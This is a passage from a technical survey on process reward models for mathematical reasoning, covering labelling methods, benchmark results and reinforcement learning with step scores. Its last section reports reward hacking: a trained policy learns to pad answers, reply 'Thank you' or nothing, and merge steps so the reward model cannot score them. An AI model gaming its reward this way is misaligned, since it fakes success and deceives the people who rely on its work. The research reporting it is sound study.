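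### Value and validity

In reinforcement learning, a value model estimates future success from the current position. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that training on rollout labels produces a value model, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct.

Changes in value from step to step are a natural measure of progress, which validity does not capture. Andes marked true but useless equations green and needed a separate check for progress. A useless equation should leave the chance of success, and therefore the value, roughly unchanged.

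An example from Wang and colleagues shows how a step's value and validity can differ. A question from a Hungarian national exam concerns a sequence that starts at 18 and changes by a constant amount d. The first six terms have the same sum as the first seven, so the seventh term, 18 + 6d, must be 0 and d must be −3. The solution that the PRM chose gives the sum of the first six terms as 108 + 30d. The correct sum is 108 + 15d, but the error cancels out if the solver adds 18 + 6d to get the sum of seven terms and sets the two sums equal. The solution reaches the right answer, and the PRM gave the faulty step 0.85. The outcome scorer ranked another solution higher, which gives the sum as 90 + 15d and ends with a wrong answer. The PRM gave that step, which is also faulty, only 0.53.

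### How the completer affects the labels

Agreement was lower on harder material than the 86% found on GSM8K. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard rollout labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Agreement ranged from 61% to 67% across seven completers from the Qwen family. Larger completers were not more accurate. A general model with 32 billion parameters agreed with the human labels 63% of the time, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed 66% of the time. A likely reason is that a stronger completer fails less often after valid steps but also reaches the correct answer more often after flawed ones.

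A PRM trained on such labels can learn both kinds of error. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, a solution correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10, but the PRM scores the step 40 out of 100. In another, the solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37, and the PRM scores that step 89.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *SCAN* that rollout labels tended to place the first mistake too early on problems that the completer could seldom solve. With a strong Qwen completer, the labels tended to place it too late on problems that the completer usually solved, because the completer had repaired the real mistake. With a Llama completer, the late placements were spread more evenly.

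*SCAN* corrects for this by dividing a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. Suppose the completer, starting from scratch, solves the valid step's problem 5% of the time and the flawed step's problem 80% of the time. The valid step's label becomes 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1, and the flawed step's becomes 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125, which puts them in the right order. If all eight rollouts fail, the label is still zero, so the correction can't help. Ding and colleagues partly avoid this by leaving out problems that the completer seldom solves, but their PRM then gets little training on hard problems.

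*SCAN* tested the result on ProcessBench, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a scorer finds the first wrong step in a solution. Its full method, which applies the correction only to steps just before the apparent error, raised the score from 19.9 to 59.1.

Xie and colleagues instead had a language model read the successful rollouts and discount any that had explicitly corrected the step in question. Agreement with the human labels rose to 67–71%, and the PRM's ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 to 44.3. They then retrained the PRM several times, replacing labels that differed too much from its own scores, which raised the ProcessBench score to 57.4. When choosing among eight solutions, the final PRM was right 75.9% of the time, about the same as a majority vote (75.8%).

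### The Qwen team's comparison of labels

The Qwen team first trained PRMs on rollout labels for solutions to about 500,000 problems. None of them beat a majority vote when choosing among eight solutions. The team then compared three sources of labels: rollouts, a language model asked to judge each step, and the people who labelled PRM800K. The rollouts and the judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions, and the table also includes Math-Shepherd's published data:

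| Source of labels | Solutions | Right answers, best of 8 | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

A majority vote got 66.2%. Among the last three rows, PRMs that were better at choosing right answers were worse at finding wrong steps, although the differences in choosing right answers are small and the differences in finding wrong steps are large.

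The Bayesian knowledge tracing evidence suggested that a scorer could predict success and still judge steps poorly, especially if its labels came from sampled completions. These results support this for hard problems but not for easy ones. On the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts scored 74.0, higher than the PRMs trained on human labels (68.2) or the judge's labels (60.9). On Omni-MATH, which has olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8, lower than the PRMs trained on human labels (44.3) or the judge's labels (36.1).

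The two PRMs trained on rollout labels also failed in opposite ways. On another olympiad set, the one trained on Qwen's data recognised only 41% of the fully correct solutions as correct. The one trained on Math-Shepherd's data recognised 94% of them, but found the first error in only 7% of the faulty solutions. The datasets differed in size, problems and completers, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

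To reduce the noise, the Qwen team kept only the solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was, about 40% of the 860,000. A PRM trained on them found errors much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team later applied the same filter to 3 million solutions and kept half. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and chose right answers 67.6% of the time, slightly better than a majority vote. The filter probably also removes some valid but unusual solutions, because a judge and a completer are likely to disagree on them.

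Hard and soft labels performed about equally well on the unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better on the filtered data. A valid step on a difficult problem can have a soft label far below 1, which makes it harder to distinguish from an invalid step. The team also tried raising the number of successful completions, out of eight, that a step needed to count as correct. A threshold of one worked best, and results got worse with each increase.

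### Drifting towards the final answer

The Qwen team warns that PRMs developed to do well at best-of-N can end up scoring outcomes. Best-of-N gives full credit for a right answer even if the reasoning is faulty, so a PRM that correctly rejects such a solution may lose accuracy. The team checked right answers from one of its policies by hand and found faulty reasoning in a substantial share of them, with a larger share on harder problems.

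ProcessBench contains 521 solutions of this kind. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found the error in about 4% of them, one trained on PRM800K in 38%, and the team's filtered 7-billion-parameter PRM in 54%. (These are averages over four sets of problems, one of which had only seven cases.)

The team also found that four published PRMs gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The final step usually states the answer, so ranking solutions by their lowest score often meant ranking them by the score of the answer.

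The emphasis on best-of-N may explain only part of the drift. If a solution ends with a wrong answer, the chance of success at its last step is zero by definition, and no earlier step can score lower. Even a perfect value model would therefore give the lowest score to the last step of every wrong solution. This part of the drift comes from what rollout labels measure, and testing PRMs differently would not remove it.

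### PRMs that report uncertainty

If a PRM's score estimates the chance of success, it should at least be accurate as a probability. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that PRM scores were often too high, especially for weaker policies and harder problems. This is unsurprising, because the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and the PRM isn't told.

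Overestimates matter when a system uses the score to decide how many solutions to sample. To get at least one right answer with probability C, it needs about:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

This calculation reverses the hard-label one: it starts from a target probability and finds the number of samples needed. If each sample has a probability p = 0.1 of being right, the system needs 29 samples for a 95% chance of at least one right answer. But if the PRM's estimate of p is 0.5, the system will stop at 5 samples, which gives only a 41% chance.

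Park and colleagues therefore trained PRMs to predict several quantiles of p. The 10% quantile, for instance, is a cautious estimate that the true value should exceed nine times out of ten. The method in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) learns a continuous curve of quantiles, so a user can choose any level of caution without retraining the PRM.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, start from the fact that K successes in N rollouts are only a sample. A step with a true success rate of 0.5 could easily produce 6 successes out of 16 one time and 10 the next. Their PRM predicts a probability distribution for p, described by its mean μ and its concentration κ. Training makes the observed count as likely as possible under that distribution. The standard deviation is:

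σ = √[μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)]

With a mean of 0.5, a concentration of 3 gives a standard deviation of 0.25, and a concentration of 99 gives 0.05. An ordinary PRM would output 0.5 in both cases.

Li and colleagues tested this on questions about images, with 16 solutions to each. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model. They also used the uncertainty to decide when to stop sampling, which they did once one solution was clearly ahead. Otherwise, they resumed from a doubtful step. This used 17 to 34% fewer tokens than always writing 16 solutions, and accuracy was slightly higher.

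The PRM's ability to detect wrong steps hardly changed. That makes sense because the distribution describes uncertainty about the success rate, not about whether the step is valid. If a completer almost always repairs a kind of mistake, the PRM can learn to give that mistake a high score with high confidence.

*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) explicitly ties step scores to the outcome. Its PRM estimates h(t), the chance that step t is the first after which the solution can't reach the right answer. The chance that a solution succeeds is the product of 1 − h(t) over its steps. Like BKT, this assumes a one-way change between two hidden states, here from a solution that can succeed to one that can't. With 128 solutions per problem from a small Qwen policy, the PRM chose the right answer on 56.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM trained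 on the same Math-Shepherd data.

### Doing without step labels

Rollouts take a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution with eight rollouts per step needs 80 completions. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) avoids them by training on verdicts about whole responses. Two extra terms in the training objective pull the score at each point towards the final score and towards the score at the next point. In effect, each finished solution serves as a single rollout from every earlier point in it.

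When a response listed the Fibonacci numbers with 10 in place of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake, then partly recovered as later numbers were correct. Nikulkov notes that these scores represent the expected outcome, not the quality of the partial response. On ProcessBench, a version trained on mathematics scored 44.9, slightly above the best earlier method of this kind in the comparison (43.2). The Qwen team's largest PRM scored 78.3, but it has nine times as many parameters and was also trained on step labels.

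*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also needs no known answers, because its PRM learns only from a language model's estimates of where the first error is. The score for each position is the sum of the logarithms of the model's probabilities that the earlier steps are correct and that this one is wrong. The language model assesses several solutions together, so its judgments of some can inform its judgments of others. But the total score could become very high when every solution was marked as having its first error at the same position, wherever the real errors were, so the researchers had to add a correction.

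The resulting PRM averaged about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 37 for the same language model judging each solution separately. Its score falls between the Qwen team's results for rollout labels (40.1) and human labels (56.5), although the PRMs had different base models. Its training doesn't depend on whether a completer can finish the problem, so a valid step isn't penalized just because the problem is hard. But the training does depend on what the language model already judges correct. If the model consistently accepts a certain kind of faulty step, the training data has no known answer to expose the mistake.

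## PRMBench and ProcessBench: which mistakes learned step scorers make

A step scorer can accept a wrong step or reject a right one, and experience with SQL-Tutor suggested measuring the two error rates separately. Two benchmarks allow this for PRMs. ProcessBench uses mistakes that language models made while solving problems, and PRMBench uses mistakes that a language model inserted on purpose.

### Finding the first error

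*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, half of which reached the right answer. The models broke lines in very different places, so another model redivided each solution into logically complete steps.

Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step. They hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. The researchers kept a solution only if at least three of up to five annotators agreed, which excluded about 30% of the solutions. Even among the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 48%.

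Among solutions with right answers, annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. A right answer is therefore weaker evidence of correct reasoning as problems get harder.

A scorer has to name the first wrong step or conclude that there is none. Let a be its accuracy on faulty solutions, where it must name exactly the right step, and c its accuracy on correct ones. The benchmark combines them as:

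F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

A scorer that accepts everything has a = 0 and c = 100, so its F1 is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 50. But F1 doesn't show whether a scorer tends to miss errors or reject correct solutions. On OlympiadBench, two Llama models prompted as critics both scored 46.7, although one rejected 30% of the correct solutions and the other only 6%.

The table combines the original results with later ones from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced a PRM called TIPS in September 2026:

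| Scorer | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's own PRM | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| ThinkPRM-14B | 65.3 | 52.9 | 59.1 |
| GenPRM-32B | 83.1 | 72.8 | 77.6 |
| Qwen team's largest PRM | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| Claude-4.7-Opus, prompted | 85.3 | 73.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct, prompted | 89.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
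| o1-mini, prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

o1-mini, a general reasoning model from 2024 with no special training as a PRM, scored highest. Every scorer did worse on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K. These results fit the idea, drawn from the LISP tutor, that learned scorers would be most reliable on short problems with few sensible solutions, although Omni-MATH's olympiad problems are also harder in other ways.

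Some PRMs also rejected far more correct work on hard problems. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, trained in roughly the same way as Math-Shepherd's PRM, accepted 99% of correct GSM8K solutions but only 43% of correct OlympiadBench ones. The OlympiadBench solutions' greater length (8.7 steps on average, against 5.1) explains little of this drop, even though more steps give the PRM more chances to reject one. If it judged each step independently, it would have to reject about 0.2% of correct steps on GSM8K and 9% on OlympiadBench to produce these results. Rollout labels could have taught it to reject more correct steps on hard problems, since they often mark valid steps as wrong there. The PRM trained on human labels fell only from 95% to 87%.

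### Planting errors

To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a particular kind of fault. The benchmark has 6,216 cases and 83,456 labelled steps, about one in six of them wrong. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

The score, PRMScore, is a weighted average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong ones. This F1 is the usual one, which balances how many steps of a kind a scorer finds against how often it is right when it reports one. The table covers the eight kinds of fault:

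| Planted fault | Average of 14 PRMs | Qwen team's largest PRM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 52.9 | 58.8 | 81.7 |
| Missing condition | 54.4 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 56.3 | 72.2 | 81.3 |
| Contradiction with another step | 58.1 | 71.1 | 85.0 |
| Subtly altered statement | 59.5 | 71.2 | 82.1 |
| False statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 84.8 |
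| False statement made with great confidence | 64.2 | 78.6 | 86.1 |

Overall, people scored 83.8 and the Qwen team's largest PRM 68.2. The best language models in the original comparison, o1-mini and a Gemini reasoning model, scored 68.8.

PRMs did worst on unnecessary steps, as experience with Andes had suggested. They also had difficulty with missing conditions, which are common in real solutions. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted 131 flaws in solutions that had reached the right answer. In the largest group, with 34 flaws, the model had performed an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without making sure that x isn't zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

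PRMBench labels some steps as wrong even though they contain nothing false. One of its problems asks for a product of four terms that contain cosines. The solution reaches a product of squared sines, switches to the formula for a sum of sines, states that this doesn't help, and then gives the right answer, 1/8. PRMBench labels eight consecutive steps as wrong, but only two of them contain a false equation. One of the others is the sum formula, which is a standard identity, yet a PRM that accepts it is counted as making a false positive.

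Going by the average number of faults per case, a little over a quarter of PRMBench's wrong steps are in the cases about unnecessary steps and circular reasoning. We can reasonably expect a PRM trained to judge correctness to accept many of these steps, which affects how we read the error rates.

### Which way scorers err

In June 2026, Agrawal and colleagues compared how often five scorers accept correct steps and reject wrong ones on PRMBench:

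| Scorer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 58.2% | 66.8 |

Qwen-PRM-7B, the smaller PRM that the Qwen team trained on filtered labels, accepted 69% of the wrong steps. Even if it accepted every wrong step in the unnecessary and circular cases, it must have accepted about 58% of the other wrong steps, so the benchmark's broad definition of a wrong step explains only part of the problem. The skewed labels in the training data probably explain some of the rest.

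GenPRM-7B errs in the other direction and rejects nearly half of the correct steps. Because most steps in the benchmark are correct, this gives it a much lower PRMScore than Qwen-PRM-7B. But the two PRMs are about equally good at telling right steps from wrong ones, since the average of the two rates is 63.1% for GenPRM-7B and 63.0% for Qwen-PRM-7B.

GenPRM-7B is strict, like a model-tracing tutor, but the tutor's designers chose to make it strict by default, whereas a PRM's strictness depends on its training data, its objective and the cut-off that turns its scores into verdicts. Users can change the cut-off, sometimes with large effects. Song and colleagues report two scores for Skywork-PRM-7B, 65.1 in their main comparison and 36.2 alongside a breakdown showing that it accepted only 30% of correct steps. They don't explain the difference, but a different cut-off could produce a gap that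 large.

A better cut-off can't fix a PRM that ranks steps badly. On ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues used GSM8K to choose the cut-off for a Skywork PRM, which had an F1 of 70.8 there. With that cut-off, its F1 on OlympiadBench was 22.9, and the best possible cut-off for OlympiadBench raised it only to 27.1.

### Valid solutions that look unusual

The tutors' record suggests that scorers will reject valid but unusual steps, and neither benchmark is a good test of this. PRMBench has 165 cases, under 3% of the total, in which every step is correct and the solution differs from the one in PRM800K. PRMs averaged 95.3 on these cases, but a scorer can do well on them by accepting every step. A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 on them and only 52.6 on the whole benchmark.

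The alternative solutions may not be very unusual either. The language model QwQ wrote them, and the researchers removed any that seemed unreasonable. A model's second solution to a competition problem is often another standard method, whereas the difficult case for a tutor was a method its author had never thought of.

ProcessBench probably has few such cases too, because the researchers dropped solutions that annotators disagreed on, and annotators are likely to disagree more often about an unfamiliar argument. The annotators also saw a reference solution, which could make a different approach look wrong. Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions from the PRM800K labellers for that reason.

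The falling acceptance of correct OlympiadBench solutions is the closest evidence available. It shows that some PRMs reject valid work on hard problems, but it doesn't separate unusual steps from difficult ones. A better test would use several correct methods for the same problem, some common and some rare, and plant the same kind of error in copies of each. A scorer that accepts everything would fail on the copies with errors.

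### Why false positives matter more in best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues argue that developers should worry more about false positives. They analyse a simplified scorer that accepts or rejects whole solutions, with best-of-N choosing at random among the accepted ones. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. With enough samples, the scorer is almost certain to accept at least one, and the chance that the chosen solution is correct approaches:

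p(1 − β) / [p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α]

This formula is the Bayesian knowledge tracing update after a correct step, with α as the guess rate and β as the slip rate. In both cases, it gives the probability that something is sound after a fallible scorer has approved it.

Suppose 20% of the samples are correct and the scorer never rejects a correct one. With Qwen-PRM-7B's false-positive rate of 69.3%, the limit on the share of accepted samples that are correct is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.693), or 26.5%. Retraining the PRM lowered the false-positive rate to 47.1%, which raises the limit to 34.7%. Sampling more solutions can't raise either limit, because the scorer accepts the extra wrong solutions at the same rate.

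False negatives have a milder effect if there are no false positives. Accuracy then approaches 100% as the number of samples grows, as long as the scorer accepts some correct solutions. If the scorer accepts every correct solution, 14 samples give a 95% chance of at least one accepted correct solution. If it rejects half of the correct solutions, the same chance requires 29 samples.

Real scorers make both kinds of error, so false negatives lower the limit too. The retrained PRM rejected 12.7% of correct steps, which would lower the limit from 34.7% to 31.7%. The limit would be about 33% for GenPRM-7B and 26% for Qwen-PRM-7B, even though GenPRM-7B's PRMScore is 15 points lower. The scorer with the higher benchmark score can therefore be the worse one for a particular use.

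These percentages are illustrative, because the formula uses error rates for whole solutions and PRMBench reports them for steps. If a wrong solution has two wrong steps and passes only if the scorer accepts both, the false-positive rate falls from 69.3% to 48% and the limit rises from 26.5% to 34%, assuming the scorer's errors on the two steps are independent. A real PRM also ranks the solutions it accepts, so its top choice may be better than a random accepted solution.

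The claim that false negatives only slow the search also depends on their being unsystematic. If the only correct solutions a policy finds for a problem use a method that the scorer always rejects, then β is 1 for that problem and no number of samples will help. The tutors' false negatives were systematic in this way, because a missing rule caused the same rejection every time.

Experiments give mixed support for the emphasis on false positives. Song and colleagues used seven PRMs to choose among eight solutions and found almost no relationship between PRMScore and the share of right answers (a correlation of −0.05). But that share varied by at most 2.4 percentage points across the seven PRMs, so there was little difference to explain. Agrawal and colleagues got better best-of-N results from their retrained PRM. The improvement was clearest for solutions from a Llama model, which were less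 like the PRM's training data than those from a Qwen model.

### Training on steps that come too early

The retraining method, PRISM, teaches a PRM to compare steps. Each training example has a problem, the steps so far, one correct next step and one wrong one. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the PRM's scores for the two, training tries to reduce:

−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

The usual objective pushes every wrong step's score towards 0 and every correct step's towards 1, whereas PRISM's objective depends only on the gap between the correct step's score and the wrong one's. If a correct step scores 0.85 and a wrong but nearly correct step scores 0.80, the usual objective pushes the second score down hard, even though the two are already in the right order, while PRISM's only widens the gap.

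PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs of this kind. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues treated later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which raised the total to about 220,000. In the ticket problem, after 2 + 3x = 20, the correct next step would be 3x = 18 and the "wrong" one could be x = 6. They give a similar example in which a solution to a quadratic equation states the root before the simplifications that lead to it.

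They mark such a step invalid because it comes too early. But x = 6 follows from the equation, and many people would write it next. Tutors that required every line had the same problem with practised students, who combine steps. A PRM trained this way may also learn to penalise such shortcuts. The stricter standard could be right for a proof, or for a model that is supposed to show its working.

The results are compatible with this worry but don't settle it:

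| Version of Qwen-PRM-7B | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Compared pairs, smaller dataset | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| Compared pairs, with later steps added (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Adding the larger dataset lowered the false-positive rate by 13.5 percentage points and raised the false-negative rate by 5.5 points. Nobody has checked whether the newly rejected steps were shortcuts. PRMBench's solutions mostly proceed in small steps, so even a strong bias against shortcuts might barely affect the results there.

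PRISM's results on ProcessBench are less favourable. On OlympiadBench problems, the retrained PRM located 58.5% of first errors, up from 54.6%, but it accepted only 72.6% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%. Its F1 fell from 66.7 to 64.8. PRISM seems to have made the PRM stricter on hard problems without making it better at judging solutions to them.

### Verifiers that write before they judge

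A generative PRM writes out its checks before giving a verdict. In one example from the TIPS researchers, a solution gives 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, on the grounds that any positive integer raised to the power 0 is 1. The rule is true, but the solution swaps the base and the exponent, and a small Qwen model identified this error in its written check. Like a buggy-rule message from a tutor, the check explains what is wrong as well as where.

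ThinkPRM and GenPRM both learned from critiques written by larger reasoning models. ThinkPRM's developers filtered the critiques with human step labels, and GenPRM's developers used rollouts. PRMs that write out their reasoning did not always score better than PRMs that only output scores. On ProcessBench, GenPRM-32B reached 77.6 and ThinkPRM-14B reached 59.1, while the Qwen team's largest PRM, which only outputs scores, reached 78.3. The Qwen model is more than twice the size of GenPRM-32B.

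*ScalePRM* makes a more direct comparison by training the same 14-billion-parameter model with and without written explanations. A larger model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided each step's label. The version that wrote only verdicts scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, while the version that also explained them scored 65.7 but worked better as a reward for training a policy.

The majority vote over repeated checks agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 89% of 788 steps, while a single check agreed on 76%. The vote also produced better training data than a checker that could see the right answer. That checker tended to approve faulty steps in solutions that reached the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't.

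Written reasoning was essential to TIPS. Its model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, gives a verdict on each step, and then judges whether the whole solution is correct. Training rewards only the final judgment, so it needs no step labels. The idea is that a model will judge whole solutions correctly more often if it checks the steps properly. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised a small Qwen reasoning model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. In a test with a related model, training added 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning and 0.7 when it gave only verdicts. Without step labels, the written reasoning seems to connect the reward to the step verdicts. ScalePRM's models learned directly from step labels, which may be why they didn't need written reasoning.

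The model that wrote out its reasoning needed much more computation, producing about 38 times as much text as the one that gave only verdicts. That is reasonable for checking one important proof, but a lot for best-of-N, where the scorer has to read every candidate. The benefit there was also small. When choosing among eight solutions, the reasoning model picked a right answer 72.8% of the time before TIPS training and 73.3% afterwards, despite the 25-point gain on ProcessBench. A majority vote, which needs no scorer, got 67.8%.

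Training on the final judgment can also make a model worse at locating mistakes. An older Qwen model became steadily better at telling whether a solution was correct, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to predict failure without locating the mistake, a risk that the work on Bayesian knowledge tracing had suggested. The researchers suggest stopping training when the accuracy of the final judgment levels off and the written checks start getting shorter.

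Gains were smaller when AI agents used tools, with accuracy at finding the first error rising from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can fail because it never looked something up, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

A verifier that searches for errors can also report errors that don't exist. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to check mathematical proofs, which often have no final answer to compare with a key. Rewarding the verifier for the right overall grade would not ensure that the problems it listed were real, so the researchers added a second check of its criticisms, which greatly reduced the number of false ones. They then used more computation for verification to label harder proofs without human help, and trained the verifier further on those labels. The risk is that the second check shares the verifier's blind spots, in which case more checking would make both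 more confident without correcting their errors.

Mang and colleagues think general-purpose PRMs miss subtle flaws, so their scorer instead grades each solution against a rubric written for that problem. Like the rule-based tutors, it requires some preparation for each problem, and it may share some of their trouble with unanticipated solutions.

### When the expert's answer is wrong

Every figure so far is accurate only if the benchmark's labels are correct, which is a reasonable assumption for a weak scorer. Suppose 3% of a benchmark's right-or-wrong labels are mistaken, independently of the scorer's own errors. If the scorer is wrong 30% of the time, the label is wrong in about 7% of the cases where the two disagree, but that share rises to about 60% if the scorer is wrong only 2% of the time.

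*TheoPhysEval* (2026), by Chandra and colleagues, tests AI agents on unpublished research-level physics problems and automatically grades only their final answers. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer counts as wrong.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found many such mistakes in other physics benchmarks. Experts reviewed 98 rejected answers to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a specialist-written benchmark. They attributed 86 to errors in the benchmark, 4 to the grader and only 8 to the model. Leaving out the faulty questions raised one model's average score from 47% to 79%. In another set of 50 questions, on condensed matter physics, 30 contained errors.

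The LISP tutor could reasonably reject programs it didn't recognize, because few of them worked. When an answer to a physics question from Humanity's Last Exam was rejected, there was more often reason to check the answer key.

Step labels probably have similar errors, since a solution has many steps and each needs its own judgment. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of ProcessBench's labels may be wrong, especially for olympiad problems. They also discarded the few solutions (under 1%) in which annotators found no mistake but the final answer differed from the key. Some of those may have been correct solutions to problems with a faulty key, and a scorer that rated them correct could have exposed the error if they had stayed in the benchmark.

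## Training a language model on step scores

Whether a policy learns to exploit a PRM's mistakes depends partly on how the training program turns step scores into updates.

### From step scores to an update

One round of training usually goes like this:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, often 8 or 16.
2. The PRM scores every step.
3. For each step, the training program combines the scores from that step onwards into a "return", an estimate of what the step led to.
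4. The program subtracts a baseline, such as the average return for the problem. The result is the step's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the policy's weights so that text with a positive advantage becomes more likely and text with a negative one less likely.

The standard return is a sum:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that can give later steps less weight. Adding up rewards suits a game in which every point has value, but it suits a solution less well, because one wrong line can spoil the answer no matter how many other lines are good.

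Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute much of the trouble with training on PRM scores to summing them. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum instead. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that score as its return, and later steps get zero.

Suppose a PRM gives positive scores to steps it judges correct and negative scores to the rest. Here are four responses to the ticket problem, with invented scores and γ = 1:

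| Response | Step scores | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Wrong solution, with 5x = 20 as step 2 | 0.9, −0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 1.8 | −0.8 |
| The same wrong solution after three harmless remarks | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, −0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 4.5 | −0.8 |
| "Let's work through this carefully", and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

If the reward is the sum of the step scores, adding three remarks such as "Let's read the question again" gives the wrong solution a higher reward than the correct one. Even the faulty step has a positive return (−0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 0.9), because the steps after it score well. Using the minimum step score instead removes the benefit of padding, but it ranks the empty response first, because that response contains no bad step.

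The logarithmic reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* creates the opposite problem. It is never above zero, so an extra line can't raise the sum, and the policy has an incentive to write as few lines as possible.

In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight before adding them up:

Weight of step i = exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

With T = 0.1, as in the experiments, nearly all the weight in the wrong ticket solution falls on step 2.

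Cheng and colleagues compare the sum and a softened minimum on a nine-step response from their own training. The PRM scored the first four steps highly and gave negative scores to four of the last five. Under the sum, the first three steps, in which the model only thought about its approach, had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and all the later steps had negative returns. Updates based on returns like these teach a policy to plan without solving anything. Under the softened minimum, all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first step the PRM had scored negatively.

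### What happened when PURE trained on a PRM

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests for one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 39.5% |
| Answer checks only | 48.3% |
| PRM only, sum | About 30% after 80 updates |
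| PRM only, minimum | 49.3% |
| PRM with the minimum, plus answer checks on a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. Using the minimum score worked for much longer, and those runs matched the MATH-500 accuracy of runs trained with answer checks in about 30% as many updates. But after 270 updates with the PRM alone, the PRM's scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, and every PRM-only run eventually failed this way. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't reflect this drop in accuracy. Without known answers, a developer would have had no reliable way to tell when to stop training.

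By the end of training, the policy was replying to mathematics problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step from the text before it, so the score can't depend on whether a solution follows.

The policy also learned to change the size of its steps. With one choice of baseline, responses with more steps lost more of their reward, and the policy ended up writing its whole solution as one very long step. Students can't change the boxes on a tutor's screen, but a policy that controls its own line breaks can leave a PRM with only one step to score.

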